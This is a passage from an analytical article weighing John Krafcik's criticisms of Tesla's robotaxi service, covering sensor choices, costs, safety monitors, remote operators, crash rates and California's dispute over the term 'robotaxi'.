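Seeing far ahead matters most at high speed. The Autopian reported that Krafcik considers highways a bigger challenge than cities for automated vehicles, but in the quote it gives, he says only that sensing and planning were "much more demanding for autonomous trucks than for slower-moving robotaxis in the city". He was comparing different vehicles as well as different roads, and a loaded truck takes longer to stop than a car on any road.

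But his reasoning does apply to cars. Cyclists and pedestrians also appear on highways, though less often, and a driverless vehicle there has less time to react and needs more distance to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is nearly five times as long at 65 mph as at 30 mph. At 65 mph a car reaches the pedestrian 100 metres away in about three and a half seconds, compared with seven and a half at 30 mph.

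Highways have no traffic lights and few junctions, which makes them easier for a supervised system most of the time. That is why many driver-assistance systems started there. A driverless system also has to deal with the rare pedestrian in the fast lane, with nobody there to take over. Waymo kept its driverless cars off highways for years, and the first Cybercabs in Austin couldn't use them either. This fits Krafcik's argument but doesn't prove it, since a company may also start in cities because most taxi customers are there.

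### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar?

For nearly two decades, engineers agreed that a driverless car needed several kinds of sensor to compensate for one another's weaknesses, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Tesla broke with that view in 2016. Musk argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. In 2019 he called lidar "a fool's errand", according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand, Waymo’s CEO Says Good Luck*.

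Krafcik's point about acuity is best understood as a reply to the argument that cameras should be enough because humans drive using their eyes. If a car's cameras are worse than human eyes, human driving doesn't show that the car can manage with cameras alone. But the cameras might be worse in ways that rarely matter, or good software might make up the difference.

His better argument is that lidar and radar are "completely different modalities of active sensing". A camera passively records the light that reaches it, and software has to work out how far away things are. Lidar measures distance directly with laser pulses. Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through fog and rain well and also reveal how fast an object is moving. A low sun that blinds one camera will probably blind another facing the same way, but it won't stop the radar.

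Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, developed the argument in a talk reported in August 2026. He accepted Musk's premise for a product that assists a driver or roughly matches human performance. But he said that for a car meant to be much safer than human drivers, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early", according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). More training would keep improving the software, but it couldn't recover what the sensors never picked up. One of his examples was a dust storm in Phoenix, where lidar identified a pedestrian barely visible to the cameras.

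Later that month, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) said that cameras "aren't enough" and that the company's driving record made this clear. The record shows that a car with cameras, lidar and radar can work, but not that a car with only cameras can't, because Waymo didn't drive those miles with cameras alone. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports a more relevant finding, though without figures, that visibility was far worse when Waymo left out one or more kinds of sensor in training. Waymo has also built a research model, EMMA, that uses neither lidar nor radar. Fortune (2025) reported that EMMA had trouble as a standalone driver, but it also needed a lot of computing power and could process only a few images at a time, so the missing sensors may not have been the main problem.

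Musk has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software must decide which to rely on when they disagree. That can happen if, for example, radar mistakes an overhead sign for an obstacle and the car brakes unnecessarily. But removing the radar doesn't correct the cameras' errors, and it makes those errors harder to detect. Waymo processes the data from each kind of sensor separately before combining it, which at least lets the software weigh disagreements.

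A stronger phrase is often attributed to Krafcik, that Tesla has "handcuffed its AI" by giving up radar and refusing lidar. Electrek puts the phrase in quotation marks, but it doesn't appear in the interview passages Electrek quotes, so it may be Electrek's own summary.

### What the sensors cost

Musk's case against Waymo's approach is mainly economic. He told investors in April 2025 that Tesla makes its cars cheaply and in large numbers, while Waymo chose "an expensive sensor suite". Electrek quoted Krafcik's reply that in the long run the sensors have a "trivial cost-per-mile impact over the useful life of a robotaxi", and added that most of the price gap comes from Waymo buying finished cars and converting them in small numbers, rather than from the sensors.

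Krafcik gave no figures, but his claim is plausible for a taxi. If lidar and radar add $10,000 to a car that lasts 300,000 miles, they cost about 3 cents a mile. Even $30,000 of equipment would cost 10 cents a mile.

The same $10,000 is harder to justify in a private car. It would add a third to the price of a $30,000 Cybercab, and an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would need 25 years to cover 300,000 miles. Tesla wants to use the same basic technology in its taxis and in the cars it sells, so it has more reason to avoid the expense than a company that runs only taxis. Krafcik's reply answers Musk's claim that sensor costs make Waymo uncompetitive as a taxi company, but it doesn't show that Tesla should put lidar in every car it sells.

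### Can driver assistance grow into autonomy?

Krafcik argued in 2021 that driver assistance won't grow into full autonomy, which would apply even if Tesla added lidar. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Boss Takes Shots At Tesla & FSD* (2021) dismissed his argument as another rival's claim that Tesla would never deliver, like those made about the Model 3.

Waymo made much the same argument in its August 2026 post, calling it a "false summit" to improve a driver-assistance system into an autonomous one. A human supervisor may correct problems before anybody notices them. Waymo says a system matures only once it drives with no human in the car. Since Krafcik used to run Waymo, this is hardly independent support for him. Axios also noted that the safety standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo, because it has the longest driverless record.

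This argument underrates an advantage of Tesla's approach. Tesla's customers drive far more miles than any taxi fleet, and each time one of them takes over, the company may learn about a mistake. If rare situations are the main obstacle, a huge supervised fleet is a good way to find them. It is harder to know what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened.

Events since 2021 count against the strongest version of Krafcik's claim. In July 2026 Tesla confirmed 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*. In September, Ashok Elluswamy announced that the Cybercab fleet alone had driven more than a million such miles. Musk says the taxis run the same FSD version as customers' cars. If those miles were truly unsupervised, software that began as driver assistance can drive without a human, at least within limited zones.

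But Krafcik said that a company couldn't "simply" develop driver assistance further and then "magically jump" to autonomy, and Tesla has done more than update its software. It has added camera washers, restricted where its taxis drive and built a new car. Whether this is the gradual path he called a misconception depends partly on how that path is defined. A clearer test would be an ordinary customer's Tesla that could drive almost anywhere while its owner slept, but Tesla's plan for 2027 covers only the zones where its taxis already run.

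## Is it a robotaxi if an employee is in the car?

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025 and began carrying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area in July, with an employee in every car. In August, Krafcik said that it was "(rather obviously) not a robotaxi if there's an employee inside the car", Electrek reported. Tesla's Austin cars clearly failed this test at the time, and they appear to pass it now. But passing doesn't prove that a service is a robotaxi, because someone could still be supervising the car from somewhere else.

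### Applying the test

The Austin service started with about ten Model Y cars, each with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat, according to S&P Global. Krafcik says these weren't robotaxis. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi gets shade thrown on it by ex-Waymo CEO* reports that Tesla described the monitors as purely a precaution, and Musk said the company was being "paranoid" about safety. If the software was doing all the driving, having an idle employee in the car wouldn't change that.

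However, Electrek reported many examples of the monitors stepping in to prevent accidents or traffic violations. Tesla's defence is also impossible to check while a monitor is aboard, because nobody can know what the car would have done alone. Krafcik's test avoids that problem, since any passenger can see whether somebody is sitting in front.

Krafcik presumably meant his test to apply only to an employee who is there to supervise the car. Taken literally, it would also disqualify a driverless taxi carrying a Tesla employee as an ordinary passenger.

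The question is easiest to answer in the Bay Area, where a Tesla employee sits in the driver's seat and uses FSD (Supervised), which requires a driver. Krafcik said that if Tesla was trying to re-create "today's Bay Area Uber experience", it had "absolutely nailed it". Tesla makes a similar point to California's regulators, maintaining that these cars aren't autonomous vehicles under state law.

If the supervisor sits in a second car behind the taxi, the test of whether an employee is in the taxi doesn't cover the case. But a human is still watching the road, and the company is still paying at least one person per ride, so the taxi isn't a robotaxi, for the same reason as before. When Tesla gave its first Austin rides without a monitor in the car in late January 2026, press reports described another Tesla following the taxis.

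The test doesn't cover remote drivers either. Someone who steers the car over a video link is still its driver, and if the link fails, the car has no driver. Krafcik evidently wouldn't count such a car as a robotaxi, because he reportedly named teleoperation as a way to fake one.

Waymo's remote assistance staff often advise its cars, but the cars still drive themselves. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in California between July and September 2026, or about one every 200 miles. A service that needs help this often still depends on people, but it can be driverless if the car keeps itself safe while it waits.

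During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars requested confirmation from staff that they could cross darkened intersections. The staff couldn't keep up, and cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Tesla (2026) pointed out that its cars had completed every ride that day. Tesla's cars had drivers, so this is little evidence about its software, but it is a fair criticism of Waymo's reliability, since stationary cars can block a fire engine. Still, Waymo's cars stopped when staff didn't answer, whereas a remotely driven car would have had nobody driving it.

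The kind of help Tesla's own remote operators give is less clear. The same filing states that operators in Austin and the Bay Area support the Austin service, and that basing them in the United States ensures "reliability for safety-critical interventions". If an operator has to step in to prevent a crash, the operator is supervising, and the ride isn't driverless even with the front seats empty. But "safety-critical interventions" could also include helping a car that has already stopped somewhere dangerous.

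Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* interprets the filing to mean that Tesla used both in-car drivers and remote operators in a single service. That seems wrong, because the drivers the filing describes are in California, while the remote operators back up the Austin service, which Tesla calls "autonomous".

Krafcik's test doesn't cover services with a very small operational domain, and it shouldn't. A Level 4 system is allowed to have limits, so a taxi that drove itself up and down one street would be a robotaxi, though not a very useful one. Waymo's service areas are also limited, ranging from about 130 square kilometres in Houston to more than 900 in Phoenix, according to Bloomberg estimates relayed by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in mid-2026. In November, Murga (2026) reported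 in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that Waymo was banned from California freeways. A small domain is misleading only if a company presents it as proof that its cars can drive anywhere.

### Waymo's own safety drivers

One objection to Krafcik's criticism is that Waymo also had safety drivers in its cars when it carried a selected group of passengers in Arizona, in an "early rider" programme that began in 2017. According to McDee (2025), in *Tesla's Robotaxi mocked by former Waymo CEO*, Krafcik replied that Waymo had been careful not to call this a robotaxi service. McDee paraphrases him, so his exact wording is unknown.

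Krafcik's answer is consistent with his test. He was criticising Tesla for calling a monitored service a robotaxi, not for using monitors, as a careful company would with unproven software. He added that the industry "would be delighted" if Tesla followed Waymo's approach.

But Waymo also called its technology "self-driving" until January 2021, including in the years when safety drivers rode in its cars. If "self-driving" means that nobody has to watch the road, Waymo too claimed more than it had shown, though it avoided the word "robotaxi". It had less to gain than Tesla, because it wasn't selling cars to the people who read its announcements.

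### "Many ways to fake a robotaxi service"

In March 2025, three months before the service opened, Krafcik made his most quoted remark about it, telling *Manager Magazin* that "there are many ways to fake a robotaxi service". The Autopian quotes only that sentence and paraphrases the rest. By its account, he listed teleoperation, cars that lead or follow the taxi, and extremely limited operating domains, and suggested that the launch might not happen at all. Gizmodo's *Robotaxi Expert Suggests Elon Musk Will Try to ‘Fake’ Cybercabs in June* credits that last idea to The Autopian instead of Krafcik, but Gizmodo was working from The Autopian's account, so this is only a weak reason to doubt that he suggested it.

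Tesla launched the service in the month it had announced. The operational domain was small, as Krafcik had suggested it might be. The cars ran in South Austin from 6 a.m. to midnight, with restrictions in bad weather, and most invitations went to prominent online supporters of Tesla. Tesla had remote staff, but that doesn't show that they drove the cars. Chase cars appeared only in January 2026, seven months after the launch. The list omits the best reason for saying that the launch wasn't a robotaxi service, which is that an employee sat in the passenger seat.

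"Fake" also wrongly suggests that Tesla hid the monitors, who sat in plain view of every passenger. It would be fairer to say that Tesla gave a supervised trial the name of a finished product.

Electrek's verdict on the remark became more favorable over time. In March 2025, it wrote that "faking" might not be "exactly the correct term". In August, it wrote that Krafcik "wasn't exactly wrong". In January 2026, it wrote that he had "specifically predicted" fake milestones and was "spot on", because the Austin cars had relied on remote monitors and safety drivers. The facts about the launch had not changed since August, although Musk had missed another deadline for removing the monitors.

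The August verdict was about right. Krafcik was correct to doubt that Tesla would open a truly driverless service in June 2025. But he described ways a company could fake one rather than making a specific prediction, and Tesla's launch only partly matched them.

### When the monitors left

Musk first said that Tesla would remove the monitors within a few months of the launch. In December 2025 he said they would be gone in three weeks. They were still in the cars on 20 January 2026, and the first rides without them followed within days. But in February, Electrek reported that the Austin fleet had about 42 cars, with fewer than a fifth available at any given time, and described the service as "still almost entirely human supervised".

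The change came mostly over the summer. On 20 August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. By 3 September, Tesla's unsupervised miles had passed a million, more than double the July total. In *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, James (2026) attributes those miles to the whole Robotaxi fleet, but the announcement may have referred only to Cybercabs.

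By December the Cybercab was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on the 10th. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* gives a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles in the whole fleet, the vast majority in Texas and Florida. The count doesn't separate cars with an employee inside from cars without one, so it doesn't show how many are driverless.

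On 2 December, Tesla announced ten million miles without explaining whether they included supervised driving. If they were all unsupervised, the fleet would have had to add nine million since 3 September, an average of about 700,000 a week, and its best week up to mid-October was 558,000. A fast-growing fleet might have reached that average, but the total more likely includes miles with a monitor aboard.

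In California, by contrast, Tesla has held a charter permit since March 2025, which lets it carry paying passengers with a human driver. By late 2025 it had completed more than 40,000 rides in the state, nearly all of which used FSD (Supervised) for at least part of the trip. As of August 2025 Tesla had not applied for the permits it would need to run cars without a driver, and it is unclear whether it has since. In 2026 the state's Public Utilities Commission confirmed that Tesla wasn't operating a robotaxi service there, according to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*.

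By Krafcik's test, Tesla launched a robotaxi in Texas in 2026. The Bay Area service that prompted his joke about Uber still did not meet that test in February 2026, when Tesla described its drivers to the commission.

### Has Tesla ever competed with Waymo?

In April 2025, after Musk had called Waymo's cars too expensive, Krafcik replied that "Tesla has never competed with Waymo". He reasoned that Tesla had "never sold a robotaxi ride to a public rider", though it had sold a lot of cars. He had earlier told Business Insider that Tesla hadn't delivered "a single fully autonomous revenue-generating ride", while Waymo was delivering a million a month (Automotive World quotes the remark).

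This was true. At the time, Tesla's ride service carried only Tesla employees. Electrek reported about 1,500 trips, all with a driver ready to take over. Tesla and Waymo weren't competing for passengers, though they were arguably competing for engineers and investors.

The claim stopped being true in June 2025 by Tesla's use of "robotaxi", when invited riders began paying $4.20 a trip, and at some point in 2026 by Krafcik's test. Tesla and Waymo are now close rivals in Austin, although Musk said "it was never a real contest". Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla drove 438,000 miles there without monitors in the week ending 18 October, compared with Waymo's average of 406,000 in the spring.

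But Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with an average that was about four months old, in the one city where Tesla is strongest. The national figures look very different:

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a week without staff aboard | 558,000 (best week to mid-October 2026) | 3.9 million (average, April to June 2026) |
| Total autonomous miles | 10 million, possibly including supervised miles (December 2026) | 271.3 million, all without a human driver (to June 2026) |
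| Vehicles | Over 1,300, with and without staff (December 2026) | At least 3,600 (sum of Bloomberg's city estimates, September 2026) |

*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026. That month, it gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone. In October, it opened to everyone in three of the 14 cities, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, after admitting riders gradually.

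Mileage somewhat overstates how much service Waymo provides. Its cars had no passenger for nearly 48% of their California miles between July and September, up from 41% in the previous quarter, and its rides in the state fell by 3% while its mileage rose by 18%. Tesla's cars must also drive empty between customers, but it isn't clear how much.

Automotive World quotes two further complaints from Krafcik's April 2025 reply, that there was "still no Tesla liability for FSD driving performance" and "still no universal robotaxi service". Waymo doesn't offer a universal service either. The complaint about liability is more useful, and liability might even be a better test of a robotaxi than whether an employee is in the car. A company that has to pay for its software's crashes has a good reason not to remove the supervisor too soon, whether that person sits in the car, in another car following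 it or in an office.

### The crash records

Tesla's early Austin rides included some alarming mistakes. Quartz's *Tesla is racing to a robotaxi future. Waymo is already there* describes one car that drove on the wrong side of the street for a few seconds and another that stopped in a crosswalk to let its passenger out. NHTSA contacted Tesla about videos of the rides.

By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 Austin crashes to NHTSA and revised an earlier report to add an injury that needed hospital treatment. Critics estimated that the fleet had driven roughly 800,000 miles by then, which would mean about 17 crashes per million miles, and called that rate four times worse than human drivers'. Waymo reported 201 collisions over 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, or 6.0 per million. That was its lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published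 figures in this form.

At first sight, Tesla's cars crashed nearly three times as often as Waymo's. There are several reasons not to rely on that ratio.

- Fourteen crashes are few. Even if the mileage estimate is exact, chance alone means that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 29 per million miles.
- The two counts follow different rules. California counts any contact, however minor, while Tesla's 14 come from federal reports.
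- Tesla had redacted every description of what happened in its crashes. Waymo's federal reports include descriptions, so readers can see, for example, whether another driver ran into a stationary car. For Tesla they couldn't.
- Most of Tesla's miles had a monitor aboard. Monitors prevent some crashes, so the software alone would probably have done worse. This bias favours Tesla.
- The periods and cities differ, and Tesla's software has changed since February.

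The comparison with human drivers is an even weaker measure of safety. "Four times worse" implies that a human has a crash about every 230,000 miles. In its own filings, Tesla uses a figure of one every 702,000 miles when it compares FSD with the average driver, and on that baseline its taxis would have been about twelve times worse. But the same arithmetic would make Waymo about four times worse than humans, because it compares every scrape Waymo reports with a human figure that leaves out many minor crashes.

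The early record suggests that keeping the monitors was sensible, because Tesla's taxis crashed often enough even with trained employees watching the road. But it isn't enough to judge whether removing them in 2026 was safe. The unsupervised miles since the summer are much better evidence, provided Tesla publishes enough detail about the crashes during those miles.

### The fight over the word in California

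In California, the dispute over what counts as a robotaxi has reached a regulator. Teslarati reported in August 2025 that Tesla described its Bay Area service as ride-hailing because it wasn't legally allowed to call it "Robotaxi". But Electrek (2025) found Tesla advertising a ride-hailing service "with Robotaxi technology", which uses the word without directly claiming that the cars are robotaxis.

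The Public Utilities Commission opened a review of its rules for autonomous ride services in August 2025. Uber proposed restrictions on how companies market rides in cars with Level 2 systems, and Waymo wanted such services to file quarterly reports. Tesla opposed both. In early 2026 Waymo went further and proposed banning companies from calling Level 2 services "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". It also wanted companies to get the passenger's consent before every trip.

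Tesla argued that the naming rule was unnecessary and outside the commission's authority over autonomous vehicles. It said that passengers consent to the use of FSD (Supervised) when they sign up, and that the driver of a Level 2 car should decide when to switch the system on. It accepted that companies should tell customers in advance that a ride may use such a system.

Electrek called Tesla's position contradictory because Tesla wanted both the lighter regulation of a supervised service and the marketing benefits of an autonomous one. The two positions are logically compatible, since a company can oppose a new rule about a word without claiming that the word describes its service. The commission doesn't appear to have decided the question.

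Waymo's proposal is narrower than Krafcik's test. It would stop Tesla from calling its Bay Area cars robotaxis, but a company testing a Level 4 car with a safety driver could still use the word because its system isn't Level 2. Krafcik's test would forbid both uses. The difference favours companies that already hold autonomous-vehicle permits, as Waymo does. A regulator mainly concerned with what passengers believe would have little reason to keep the distinction.
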